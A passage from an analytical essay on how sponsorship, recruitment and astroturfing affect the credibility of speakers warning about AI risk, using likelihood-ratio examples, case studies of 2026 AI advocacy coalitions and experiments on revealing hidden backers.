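But recognising a tactic doesn't always make people more sceptical. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge could make people find a message more credible. *Priming Skepticism* points out that the original concept of persuasion knowledge also covered tactics people trust, and that researchers have often prompted participants with material that only arouses suspicion. Some of the scepticism in this literature may therefore come from the prompts.

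### How much a few recruits cost

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of seeing it if a claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update, a listener multiplies the prior odds of the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence, while a ratio of 1 is no evidence because the listener was equally likely to see it either way.

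Suppose that a speaker whom nobody has recruited speaks out with probability *a* if the warning about AI is right and *b* if it is wrong. Advocates have recruited a share *s* of the potential speakers, and recruits speak with probability *c* either way. For a listener who hears one speaker and cannot tell the two groups apart, the ratio is:

((1 − *s*)*a* + *sc*) / ((1 − *s*)*b* + *sc*)

The table uses the invented values *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.9, and assumes a listener who initially gives the warning a 20% chance of being right. The second and third columns show the average number of people who speak out among 1,000 who might.

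| Share recruited | Speakers if the warning is right | Speakers if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 10 | 71% |
| 1% | 207 | 28.8 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 10% | 270 | 108 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 50% | 550 | 460 | 1.2 | 23% |

The ratio falls steeply at first. With one in ten recruited, two thirds of the speakers are still volunteers if the warning is right. If it is wrong, there are only 18 volunteers and 90 recruits. The ratio started high because hardly anyone of this kind would speak up without good cause, and it takes few recruits to change that.

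Sponsorship weakens the evidence from expected messengers much less. A safety researcher might speak with probability 0.9 if the warning is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, a ratio of 1.5. Recruiting one researcher in ten lowers that ratio only to 1.4. Advocates therefore damage the evidence most when they pay for surprising speakers.

Sponsorship also makes volunteers less credible. A listener who could identify the recruits would ignore them and give every volunteer the full ratio of 10. When nobody can identify them, everyone gets 2.5, including an officer who has never met a donor.

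The example undervalues what recruits say because it assumes that they speak whether or not the warning is right, when real people can turn an offer down. Suppose that recruits investigate first, and speak with probability 0.9 if the warning is right but only 0.3 if it is wrong. With one in ten recruited, the ratio is then 5.6 and the listener's belief rises to 58%. Even if every speaker were a recruit, the ratio would still be 3. A recruit's word is informative if he or she would have refused to speak on poor evidence, and a briefing makes it easier to refuse than a script does.

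On these assumptions, sponsorship can make a speaker's word worthless as evidence, but it can't make listeners less likely to believe the warning. Explaining a backlash requires a further assumption, for instance that listeners think advocates recruit when volunteers are scarce. If advocates recruit 5% of potential speakers when the warning is right and 30% when it is wrong, with the original values otherwise unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.83. A listener who hears a speaker should then lower their probability that the warning is right from 20% to 17%. A campaign that looks desperate for spokespeople may have this problem.

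Sponsorship also does little damage when a messenger's word was weak evidence to begin with. A pastor who worries about AI because God made people in his own image would probably worry whether or not engineers can control it. If pastors speak with probability 0.1 when the warning is right and 0.08 when it is wrong, an unpaid pastor's word has a ratio of 1.25 and should move the listener from 20% to 24%. Recruiting one pastor in ten lowers that to 22%, a small loss. A congregation may still value the pastor's view of what AI would do to human dignity, but the ratio doesn't measure the value of moral guidance.

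### Old records, long searches and shared briefings

It matters a great deal whether a messenger spoke out before or after being sponsored. Suppose that an officer published a warning about AI years before any advocate got in touch, and now accepts a grant to give talks about it. The old article keeps its ratio of 10. If the officer would have taken the money whether or not they believed the warning, the talks have a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio is still 10. The grant brings the existing evidence to a larger audience but doesn't add to it.

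There is some evidence that real observers reason like this. Rosenfield and Stephan showed students a videotape of a man called Bob insulting another member of an encounter group. Beforehand, the students read about Bob's temperament and how much the group approved of open hostility. By the discounting principle, the more the group approved, the less the students should have attributed the insult to Bob's nature, but the group's attitude made no such difference. In a second experiment, each student read only one of the two descriptions, and discounting appeared, though for judgements of Bob's nature it appeared only after a statistical correction. Rosenfield and Stephan concluded that prior information about a cause fixes people's view of it, whatever they learn about other causes.

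They also cite a 1968 experiment by Jones and colleagues that is closer to the case of a sponsored speaker. Observers judged the attitudes of people who had been offered different sums to perform a task. They discounted for the money only when they didn't know what the person had thought of the task beforehand. That is encouraging for an officer whose earlier views are on record in an old article, although a laboratory task is very different from politics.

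A record from before the sponsorship protects a messenger's credibility only on claims the record already contains. An officer's past warnings about autonomous weapons, for example, don't make a new warning about extinction more credible. The audience also has to know that the record exists and how old it is. The protection weakens once people expect grants to go to those who speak up, because an early warning may then be an attempt to get one. By this standard, Public First Action's support for Republicans who had already backed guardrails is fairly safe, as long as the lawmakers stick to what they said before.

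Searching for speakers can weaken the evidence even if nobody is paid. Suppose an organiser searches a list of 1,000 retired officers for five who will warn about AI. On the rates in the table, about 200 would give that warning unprompted if it is right, and about 20 if it is wrong. The organiser finds five in either case, so their warnings together have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, though all five officers may be sincere.

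Now suppose nobody searches, and a listener happens to hear of one in forty of the officers who speak out. The listener would hear of five on average if the warning is right, but only 0.5 if it is wrong. Hearing of five is therefore about 1,100 times as likely if the warning is right. That figure is only illustrative, because real officers talk to each other and real listeners don't know the rates. But five officers who came forward on their own are clearly better evidence than five whom an organiser went looking for.

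An organiser could restore much of the value of a messenger's word by saying how many people they approached. It would be impressive if five out of ten agreed to speak, but five out of 1,000 would count against the warning, since about 20 should have agreed even if it were false. Campaigns have little reason to publish a number like that.

The value of several speakers also depends on how they reached their views. If five people judge independently and each one's word has a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 32, and the listener's confidence in the claim rises from 20% to 89%. If all five repeat one briefing, the combined ratio stays at 2 and the listener's confidence rises to 33%.

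Independence here has the meaning given in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*. A source is independent if, given whether the claim it reports on is true or false, its report does not depend on what the other sources report. Independent speakers can still agree, and often will, because the same facts convinced them.

The four extra speakers add no evidence if they only repeat the briefing, because they are as likely to repeat a wrong briefing as a right one. The second speaker's ratio is the probability of agreeing with the first if the warning is right, divided by the probability of agreeing if it is wrong. For someone who repeats whatever is in the briefing, even if only 40% of the time, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1.

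Speakers who check a briefing fall in between. If each of the other four would endorse it with probability 0.8 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, each endorsement multiplies the listener's odds by 1.33. All five together then multiply the odds by 6.3, which takes the listener from 20% to 61%.

Philosophers disagree about how far to press this. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind such discounting is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One kind of case does suggest caution. A colonel who hears briefings from both sides of the AI debate and repeats one of them adds some evidence, provided that colonels tend to pick the better-informed side, but a colonel briefed only by a safety group hasn't chosen between sides.

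### Sincere speakers and believed speakers

Sponsored speakers may well mean what they say, as their defenders often argue, but sincerity resolves only one of a listener's doubts.

Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken that separated the effect of a speaker's ties from the effect of the audience. Participants read about a town in the American West whose main industry was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of a quick and expensive clean-up. Some participants learned that the lawyer had earlier ties to environmental or industrial interests. Others learned that the audience was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

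When the speech matched the lawyer's past ties, participants thought the lawyer was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When the speech suited the audience, they thought the lawyer was insincere and was saying what people wanted to hear, which Wood calls a reporting bias. Both perceived biases made the speech less persuasive than when it went against what participants expected.

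A sponsor can create either bias. A colonel who keeps quiet about doubts in order to keep a grant has a reporting bias. A colonel who has learned everything they know about AI from the sponsor's reading list has a knowledge bias, which sincerity doesn't remove. Joe Allen's assurance that nobody could tell him what to say addresses only reporting bias. Selection is another problem because a sponsor who funds only sincere and independent-minded people will find some who believe the warning, whether or not it is right.

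How authentic a messenger seems depends on how many speakers the listener thinks were recruited, and the listener may guess too high or too low. Suppose one speaker in ten is a recruit but the listener believes none are. The listener ends up 71% confident when the evidence supports 38%. The sponsor gains this extra confidence by keeping the recruitment secret, which makes the listener's belief less accurate.

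Suppose that nobody has recruited anyone, but the listener has heard accusations of astroturfing like the one David Sacks made and assumes that half the speakers are recruits. This listener ends up at 23% when the evidence supports 71%. An opponent can cause this error just by making recruitment seem common, without exposing anyone. The speakers can do little about it, since an honest volunteer and a capable recruit would insist they were sincere in much the same words.

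### Whether it matters who pays for an argument

Sponsorship doesn't weaken an argument that listeners can check for themselves. For example, anyone can consider whether an army should field a weapon that it cannot recall. If a general argues the point well, the argument is just as good when a safety group paid for the general's flight.

But few voters can judge most of what they would need to know about AI risk, such as whether a test of a language model really shows deception or whether a company's safeguards would hold up in a stronger system. They rely on someone's word, so it matters why that person is giving it. Advocates who recruit a general for his or her credibility have already accepted this, because if the argument alone were persuasive, a researcher in Berkeley could make it just as well.

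Payment can also affect which arguments a listener hears. A sponsor may fund ten accurate talks about the dangers of AI and none about the weak points in the case for concern. A listener who checks each claim in those talks will find nothing wrong but may still come away too worried.

A ratio of 1 is a reason to give a paid speaker's word no weight, but not to treat the speaker's claims as false. The listener's estimate stays where it started, at 20% in the example. Listeners who learn of the money can keep the parts of the argument they were able to check themselves. For the rest, they need another source, preferably one the same sponsor did not choose.

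## Organic convergence and astroturfing told apart

A listener has to know how several speakers came to agree before judging what their agreement means. A joint statement from a populist broadcaster, a teachers' union and an evangelical association demanding human control of AI would read the same whether each reached that view separately, an organiser persuaded them, or someone was using their names without telling them why.

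### What the terms mean

Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas is usually credited with the term "astroturf lobbying", which compares fake public support to artificial grass. CoalSwarm, an online encyclopaedia about the coal industry, uses "astroturf" for apparently grassroots groups that corporations, trade associations, political interests or public relations firms mainly conceived, created or funded. Without the word "apparently", the definition would include most charities with one large donor. CoalSwarm also quotes a definition from the magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, in which organisers manufacture support almost instantly from activists who are uninformed or recruited by deception. By this definition, astroturfing can deceive the recruits as well as the public.

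*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* defines political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. The accounts may belong to real people, and they need not spread false news. A campaign can therefore post only true statements about AI and still be astroturfing if its participants falsely appear to be unconnected.

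The literature on front groups comes largely from tobacco research. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, tobacco companies usually hide or minimise their ties to such groups, so that a range of independent third parties seems to support the industry. A front group can minimise its ties without lying outright by naming its sponsor on a page that hardly anyone reads.

Tobacco companies also recruited real allies. *The Policy Dystopia Model* treats recruiting supporters and fabricating them as separate techniques, and sorts the recruits by what they had in common with the industry. Growers and wholesalers shared its commercial interests. The companies could persuade restaurants and petrol stations, with arguments of varying quality, that their sales depended on tobacco. A third group of organisations had no business connection to the industry, and the companies recruited them by adopting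 their agendas and making arguments about freedom or fair taxes. The paper calls these "grafted" interests and counts more than 50 coalitions built on them.

AI safety advocates who approach pastors by talking about human dignity are grafting too. The comparison is unflattering, but grafting doesn't make the pastors' support fake. The pastors may not know, however, what the advocates want from them.

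An open coalition is a group of organisations that publicly work together on a shared demand but otherwise remain independent. *Counter-Discourse Activism on Social Media* cites a study of anti-globalisation networks that describes such an arrangement, in which diverse groups gather in "broad umbrella spaces" around a few common principles "while preserving their autonomy".

In organic convergence, different groups come to support the same policy without an organiser. Economists often illustrate it with Baptists and bootleggers, who both want the law to close bars on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for the extra business. In *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America*, the sociologist Edward Walker (2012) calls tacit coalitions "rare and fortuitous" and adds that businesses often have to "manufacture their own Baptists". He estimated that the consultants who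 help them do this were then earning about $1 billion a year.

These descriptions can overlap. People who converged on their own may later form a coalition, and a sponsor may hide its part in a coalition whose members really agree. A single label for a whole campaign will often misdescribe some of the people in it.

### Six questions

The definitions suggest six things to find out about any campaign.

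1. Who held the view first, the speaker or the sponsor? An old speech or article is the best evidence of organic convergence.
2. Who founded the group? Ordinary members may have started it, or a company or advocacy organisation may have started it for them.
3. Who pays? The answer should include the donors behind the immediate payer, because money often passes through a nonprofit and an agency on its way to a speaker.
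4. Who controls the message? Independent participants can change the text, refuse to sign it or leave.
5. What do the organisers tell the public, and their own recruits, about all this?
6. Do the claimed supporters exist, and did they agree to what the organisers say they support?

Astroturfing means misrepresenting who founded a campaign, who funds it, who writes its messages or how many people support it. Money and organisation are neither necessary nor sufficient. A farmers' union has founders, donors and speechwriters, as is normal in politics, and tells its members when to telephone their senators, but it isn't astroturf because it presents itself as a farmers' union. Someone who posts under ten invented names about a cause he believes in is astroturfing even if nobody pays him.

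A campaign's connections also don't show whether it is organic or astroturfed. *Counter-Discourse Activism on Social Media* describes Parasite Street, a British campaign against television programmes that made a spectacle of people on benefits. Its organisers saw their work as grassroots, yet they publicised it through a mailing list of established activists and the social media account of UK Uncut, an anti-austerity group. In *Grassroots for Hire*, Walker found that some advocacy groups now outsource their organising to the same consultants that large companies use.

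Failing to mention a sponsor is harder to classify than lying about one. A sensible test is what an ordinary person would assume from the way a group presents itself. Few readers assume that a Washington think tank has no donors just because it doesn't list them. But most people who hear of a parents' coalition will assume that parents started it, so a company that started one has misled them unless it corrects that impression.

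Open sponsorship makes a citizens' group weak evidence of public demand, but it doesn't make the group a deception. Someone who prefers CoalSwarm's emphasis on founding and funding might object that this lets rich sponsors off too lightly, because a group that would collapse without its one donor has artificial support, no matter how honest its website is. Such a group's existence is evidence of the donor's enthusiasm, but little evidence of how many citizens share it. Still, plenty of sincere people can't afford to organise, and it would be a mistake to call them fake because somebody else paid for the meeting room.

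### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute published this declaration on 4 March 2026, two months after the meeting of about 90 leaders in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not who said it, and the guest list remains private.

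Some signers plainly held their views first. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union already had its own guardrails for AI in schools, and that it and the Institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She also said that the union had spent a lot of time talking to Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, in the preceding months. Her case looks like convergence followed by cultivation. A union's opinion about classrooms also covers only part of the declaration. According to the Institute's own announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration has 33 principles, which range from labels on chatbots to a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for some executives.

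The Institute involved at least some of its guests in writing the text. Hardin describes several drafting workshops before the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify the result, and Weingarten helped with the draft although she could not attend the meeting. But neither Hardin nor Nguyen says who settled disagreements about the wording, who paid for the guests' travel, or whether any of the signing organisations receive grants from the Institute.

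The least popular position in the declaration won approval from 94% of those present. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds, because the Institute chose the guests and deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events through their size and money. That is a good reason to keep them out of a drafting session, but without opponents present, the vote does not measure how much opposition there is.

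The Institute commissioned a poll in February to look for wider support. Nguyen reports that support ranged from 69% for the principles against monopoly and concentrated control to 80% for those on human control and the protection of families. Hardin gives 83% for the single statement that humanity must remain in control of AI. These results show that the principles are popular, although few people would tell a pollster that they oppose protecting children from exploitation by companies. They don't show that the public had been asking for this declaration.

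The claimed supporters exist, though one was initially misidentified. Nguyen's article first listed the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute. The Verge later corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the logos of more than 40 organisations, but not all are unexpected allies. Several were already campaigning about AI, including the Future of Life Institute itself, ControlAI, Pause AI, the Seismic Foundation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Common Cause appears twice, once for its California branch.

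On the whole the declaration is the work of an open coalition. The Institute put its name on the announcement, and the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank that signed, posted the opening of Nguyen's article on its own website. The Institute's language is less careful than its disclosure. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the document a guide for "a powerful and growing movement of ordinary Americans". Ninety invited leaders are not that, and the Institute was at the same time launching an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states to reach the ordinary Americans in question. Joe Allen, who attended both the New Orleans meeting and an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan, told the group that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that the most they could do was inspire one. (Allen is himself a senior fellow at Humans First, which AI safety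 staff started, so he is a less independent witness than Bannon.)

### Coxon, Sanders and Bannon on one programme

Little about the Institute's next large gathering was hidden. On 14 September 2026, Axios reported that the Institute was organising a "Pro-Human Assembly" for the following day. The speakers were to include Senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic over safety fears, and Bannon was also to take part. The programme also included Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican; Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals.

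The participants gave Axios different reasons. Bannon accused "the Oligarchs" of lying about the dangers of acceleration. Weingarten wanted politicians to value safety as much as innovation, and praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on pupils' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children without trading a good online safety law for a bad AI law. People reading from one script would probably not have given such varied reasons, but organisers can choose speakers with different reasons because the variety looks good.

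The Institute coordinated when and where people spoke, under its own name, and nothing in Axios' report suggests that it misrepresented the event. An audience that knew the Institute had chosen the speakers could still learn from what each said, but it should not treat the length of the programme as a measure of how many people agree.

Some people suspected an organised campaign behind Coxon's resignation too. His employment record is the better evidence against this, since he had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up a job to say what he said. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, argued instead that no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views on X in a day. This is a poor argument, because an organised message can also interest many people or be promoted by a platform.

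### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, jointly announced a Californian ballot measure on children and AI, after each had proposed its own (Common Sense Media, 2026). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, on why the company wanted the partnership. Anyone who followed Californian technology policy could have known that OpenAI backed the measure.

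OpenAI was much less open about the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The San Francisco Standard broke that story, and other outlets retold it. According to Wilkins's summary of the Standard's report in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition, which then asked child-safety groups around the country to endorse a set of policy proposals. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that neither the outreach messages nor the coalition's website mentioned OpenAI, and that the Standard described the coalition as entirely funded by the company. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the ballot measure. According to the blog of MysteriumVPN, which sells privacy software, three OpenAI lawyers set up the coalition's political committee on 8 January, the day before the joint announcement.

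The local television station NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the group, according to *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. That wording makes it sound as if OpenAI had joined a coalition of parents that others had started, which is close to the opposite of what the Standard found.

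The endorsing groups were real and had cared about child safety long before OpenAI wrote to them. The Standard called the proposals vague but fairly uncontroversial, so many of the groups may have agreed with all of them. But at least two withdrew when they learned who was behind the coalition. One anonymous organiser did not accuse the coalition of lying but called its emails "pretty misleading".

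Even if these groups agreed with the text, they probably had good reason to refuse OpenAI their endorsement, because an endorsement also lends a reputation to whoever collects it. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, had joined child-safety advocates in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, which they thought would limit families' ability to sue. Josh Golin of FairPlay for Kids, who declined to join the coalition after discovering OpenAI's part in it, said he did not want the company to write its own rules for dealing with children. Someone with that view could consistently support a proposal from other parents and reject the same proposal from OpenAI.

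The January announcement disclosed support for a ballot measure, and OpenAI's defenders could point to it. But a charity director who gets an email in March from a group with "parents" in its name might not connect the two. On the reported facts, the coalition fits the tobacco researchers' description of a front group. It also fits the *Campaigns & Elections* definition of astroturfing fairly well, because the organisers misled the people they were recruiting. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment but had received none when it published.

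### Build American AI's paid creators

Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that lifestyle influencers were secretly paid to cover an assigned subject. According to her report, as quoted in Obsolete, marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video to amplify Build American AI's message that China's technological rise is a threat. A staff member of SM4, the agency running the campaign, told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting Chinese AI as a danger to Americans' safety and well-being. The campaign had also offered Lorenz money, which made the story easy for her to get.

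A creator who accepted the offer might already have been worried about China, but viewers had no way to know. They saw a familiar person raise a new subject and were not told that a political group had chosen it. The creators and their followers were real, but it was deceptive to let a paid message pass for a personal one.

Safety groups also pay creators, for example through the Frame Fellowship. The fellowship let fellows decide what opinions to express, which gave them much more control than an assignment to warn about China. But if a fellow never mentions the fellowship, viewers are missing similar information, however good the sponsor's intentions.

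Two accounts on X went further than hidden payment. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, connected both to Build American AI, though the accounts seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI. "John Doomer" posed as one of them and posted violent material, including a picture of an assault rifle. Build American AI said that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. Most astroturfing fakes support for the sponsor, but "John Doomer" was a fake opponent who could make sincere critics of AI look dangerous. This is the clearest case described here of a claimed speaker who did not exist.

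It is harder to say who ultimately paid. OpenAI told Lorenz that it had given no funding or other support to Build American AI or its sister organisation, Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, which the company says he did in a personal capacity. According to Obsolete, the director of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer journalist, but OpenAI again denied this. When Johnston found that a contractor was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics, Leading the Future blamed an outside vendor. Each extra layer makes it easier for the people at the top to deny responsibility, and less likely that the creator knows whose message it is.

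Walker (2014) argues in *The industry behind TurboTax's astroturfing* that the most deceptive campaigns often backfire because journalists and advocacy groups have a good chance of discovering them. OpenAI's coalition and Build American AI both fit that pattern. But undetected campaigns go unrecorded, so these cases can't show how often concealment fails.

### One general, one speech, five arrangements

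Suppose a retired general gives a speech arguing that the army should not field any AI system it cannot switch off. She published an article making the same argument five years ago, before any advocate had heard of her. She believes all of it, and the speech is word for word the same in each of the following arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays her | Who drafts the speech | What the audience hears about backers | Claimed supporters |
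|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | Nobody | She does | There are none | None |
| Named sponsor | A safety group, $10,000 | She does | The programme gives the group's name and the fee | None |
| Unnamed sponsor | A safety group, $10,000 | She does | Nothing | None |
| Open veterans' group | A safety group, which founded the veterans' group | The safety group's staff, with her approval | The founder, the money and the drafting | 200 real members |
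| Front group | A safety group, through an intermediary | The front group's staff, with her approval | Veterans started and paid for it, as she also believes | 3,000 invented members |

She already held the view in every row, so a listener who knows the old article has little reason to care about the $10,000. A listener who doesn't know it should care, but naming the sponsor at least gives them a reason to ask what she thought before.

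The open veterans' group is not astroturf, though it has more organisation and money behind it than the general who simply took a fee. Listeners should treat the speech as the safety group's position, which a general with relevant experience has read and endorsed. They might reasonably give her less credit for its details, since someone else chose which facts to include. The membership shows that 200 people were willing to join, but it doesn't prove that veterans were looking for such a group.

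The front group is the worst deception in the table, and an audience that discovers it should ignore the 3,000 members and distrust the safety group. But the front group also deceived the general, so the discovery doesn't count against her honesty, and her article and experience are as good as they were before.

The general who doesn't disclose her fee has a bigger problem. Some definitions of astroturfing would not cover her, because she hasn't invented members or pretended to lead a movement. But she let the audience think she had come on her own initiative. If the fee comes out later, listeners will have reason to doubt anything she says that isn't in the old article, because they will know she kept a relevant fact from them.

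## What experiments found when hidden backing was revealed

Listeners may not discount a sponsored speaker by the amount a calculation suggests they should. Researchers in several fields have tested how people respond when they learn who is behind a message. None of the experiments described here is about AI, and most of the sponsors are companies with an obvious interest in the outcome. On the whole, people who learn of hidden backing think worse of the speaker and the sponsor, but often keep at least part of the opinion the speaker gave them.

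### Three front groups before and after exposure

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) followed 204 undergraduates at three Midwestern universities through four weekly sessions. The researchers chose three real groups whose names were misleading about their aims. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed government rules on litter. The researchers named one of each group's actual corporate sponsors: Exxon-Mobil, Merck and Pepsi-Cola, respectively.

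In the first week the students gave their opinions, and the researchers assigned each student an issue on which he or she favoured government action. In the second week 116 students read a general warning about front groups, while the other 88 read an unrelated magazine column. In the third week everyone read a press release from the front group, and in the fourth they read a news story of about the same length that named the company and explained what the group really wanted. The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

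| | Week 1: before the campaign | Week 3: after the press release | Week 4: after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Support, students who had no warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Support, students who had the warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
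| Company's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |
| Company's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

After the press release, students supported government action less and liked the front group more. After the news story revealed the companies' backing, support for government action returned almost to its starting point, and students rated the front group's credibility 0.60 points lower than before the campaign began. The companies lost about half a point on both measures. They had gained nothing significant from the campaign before then, because students didn't know they were behind it. A funder who secretly backs a pastor similarly risks its reputation with no chance of improving it.

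Pfau and colleagues concluded that exposure completely cancels a front group's influence, but the separate results for warned and unwarned students make that doubtful. Warned students finished slightly above where they started, while unwarned students recovered only 0.14 of the 0.38 points they had lost, a little over a third. Most people who come across a front group have not read a warning about front groups two weeks earlier, so the unwarned students better show how much a newspaper story can undo. The fraction is rough because there were only 88 unwarned students and the researchers did not test the difference in recovery.

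A larger weakness is that every group received both the press release and the news story. The students' opinions might have drifted back within a week anyway, since the researchers themselves argue that opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The drop in the third week may also reflect how the issues were chosen. People selected for high scores usually score a little lower the next time, whatever they read in between, and these students were working on issues they had initially viewed favourably.

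The damage to the groups and companies is harder to attribute to anything but the news story. Their ratings ended well below where they began among students in three states of mind about three different issues. But the effect may be smaller outside the classroom. The students read a full article about a group they had encountered the week before, whereas a newspaper reader may skim the headline and never connect it with a press release.

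### Fake citizens compared with an open ally

*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) reports an experiment conducted three years earlier, in which business students at a German university read one of two stories about a referendum on executive pay. The researchers based the astroturf version on a real Swiss campaign, in which an agency recruited students to pose as critical citizens and post comments against the proposal from fake email accounts. They made up the other version for comparison. In it, a pro-business student association openly allied with the main business lobby to argue the same case.

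On a 7-point scale, readers of the astroturf story rated the organisation's trustworthiness at 2.82 on average, against 3.58 for the open alliance. The gap of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average) is large for an experiment of this kind. Authenticity ratings averaged 3.3 for the astroturf story and 3.74 for the open alliance, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052).

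Fake citizens damaged trust more than they damaged perceived authenticity, probably because the questionnaire treated an authentic organisation as one that is true to itself and its values. A business lobby that cheats on behalf of business can still look true to itself. Lock and Seele did not ask the separate question of whether a speaker, such as a pastor or a general, seems to mean what they say.

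The sample was small. Of the 220 students in the class, 138 took part, and the researchers kept 82 valid answers after removing people who had not understood the English text or had failed other checks. If the astroturf story was harder to follow than the other one, these exclusions could have made the two groups different. The students also learned of the deception from the outset, so none of them had trusted the campaign before finding out. Lock and Seele did not ask whether the story changed anyone's view of executive pay.

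The 3.58 may be the more useful number for advocates. Readers gave that score, which is below the midpoint of the scale, to an interest group that worked openly with a student association. Openness did not make these readers trust the group, though they rated it much higher than one that used fraud.

### When naming the funder changed little

In 2011 Charles Cho and colleagues published an experiment with climate websites. People who browsed astroturf sites were less certain afterward about the causes of global warming and humans' part in it than people who browsed grassroots sites. Naming a site's funder made no significant difference. DeSmog (2011), a website that investigates climate misinformation, noted that participants found the astroturf messages less trustworthy but were influenced anyway, especially if they cared little about the issue.

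DeSmog was surprised that the funder had not mattered. It suggested this might be because the only clue on the site was the name "ExxonMobil", and it is unclear what that name meant to the participants. When a journalist or blogger reveals a sponsor, readers usually also learn things such as what the company wants and how it has behaved before. Naming a sponsor on a web page may meet the legal requirement for disclosure while telling the audience almost nothing about the sponsor.

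Experiments on ballot measures have produced similarly mixed results, though with more trusted donors. In *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie (2024) showed 327 students real advertisements about three Californian measures. Half the versions ended with a line naming a major funder that similar students had rated as trustworthy. Some participants first read a newspaper editorial that argued against the advertisement.

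Without the editorial, naming the funder changed support by between one and five percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. After the editorial, naming the funder made the advertisement more effective in one of three cases. That advertisement asked for a "no" vote on a measure about municipal electricity. The measure was supported by 51% of students who saw the advertisement without a funder's name and 33% of those who saw it with the name of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Naming the Nature Conservancy left support for a measure on taxes and fees almost unchanged, at 40% compared with 39% when no funder was named, and naming Whole Foods did not significantly increase support for a measure to label genetically modified food.

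The two failures to find an effect are weak evidence that disclosure does nothing. Even if all 327 students took part in each test, only about 82 saw each version, and an experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The sample also included 217 Democrats and only 23 Republicans. The results suggest that a group can name a donor its audience likes without losing anything, but they don't show what happens when a safety group names a donor that conservatives dislike.

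Lesenyie also describes an earlier experiment by Weber and colleagues, in which an invented group called Citizens for a Safer America was as persuasive to admirers of the National Rifle Association as the association itself. Sponsors don't seem to lose their own supporters by using a bland name, and they may reach people who would reject their real name, which is presumably why so many groups have bland names.

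A third kind of result concerns voters' knowledge rather than their opinions. In *Information at the Margin* (2013), Primo surveyed 1,066 registered voters in Florida about a hypothetical measure that would take a tax benefit from businesses that knowingly employed unauthorised workers. One group voted straight after reading the text, while the others could first browse newspaper articles, a voter guide and two advertisements. Primo concluded that once voters had the other material, information from disclosure laws added very little to their knowledge of where interest groups stood. He reasons that voters who have seen estate agents rally against a measure learn nothing from a record of the agents' donations.

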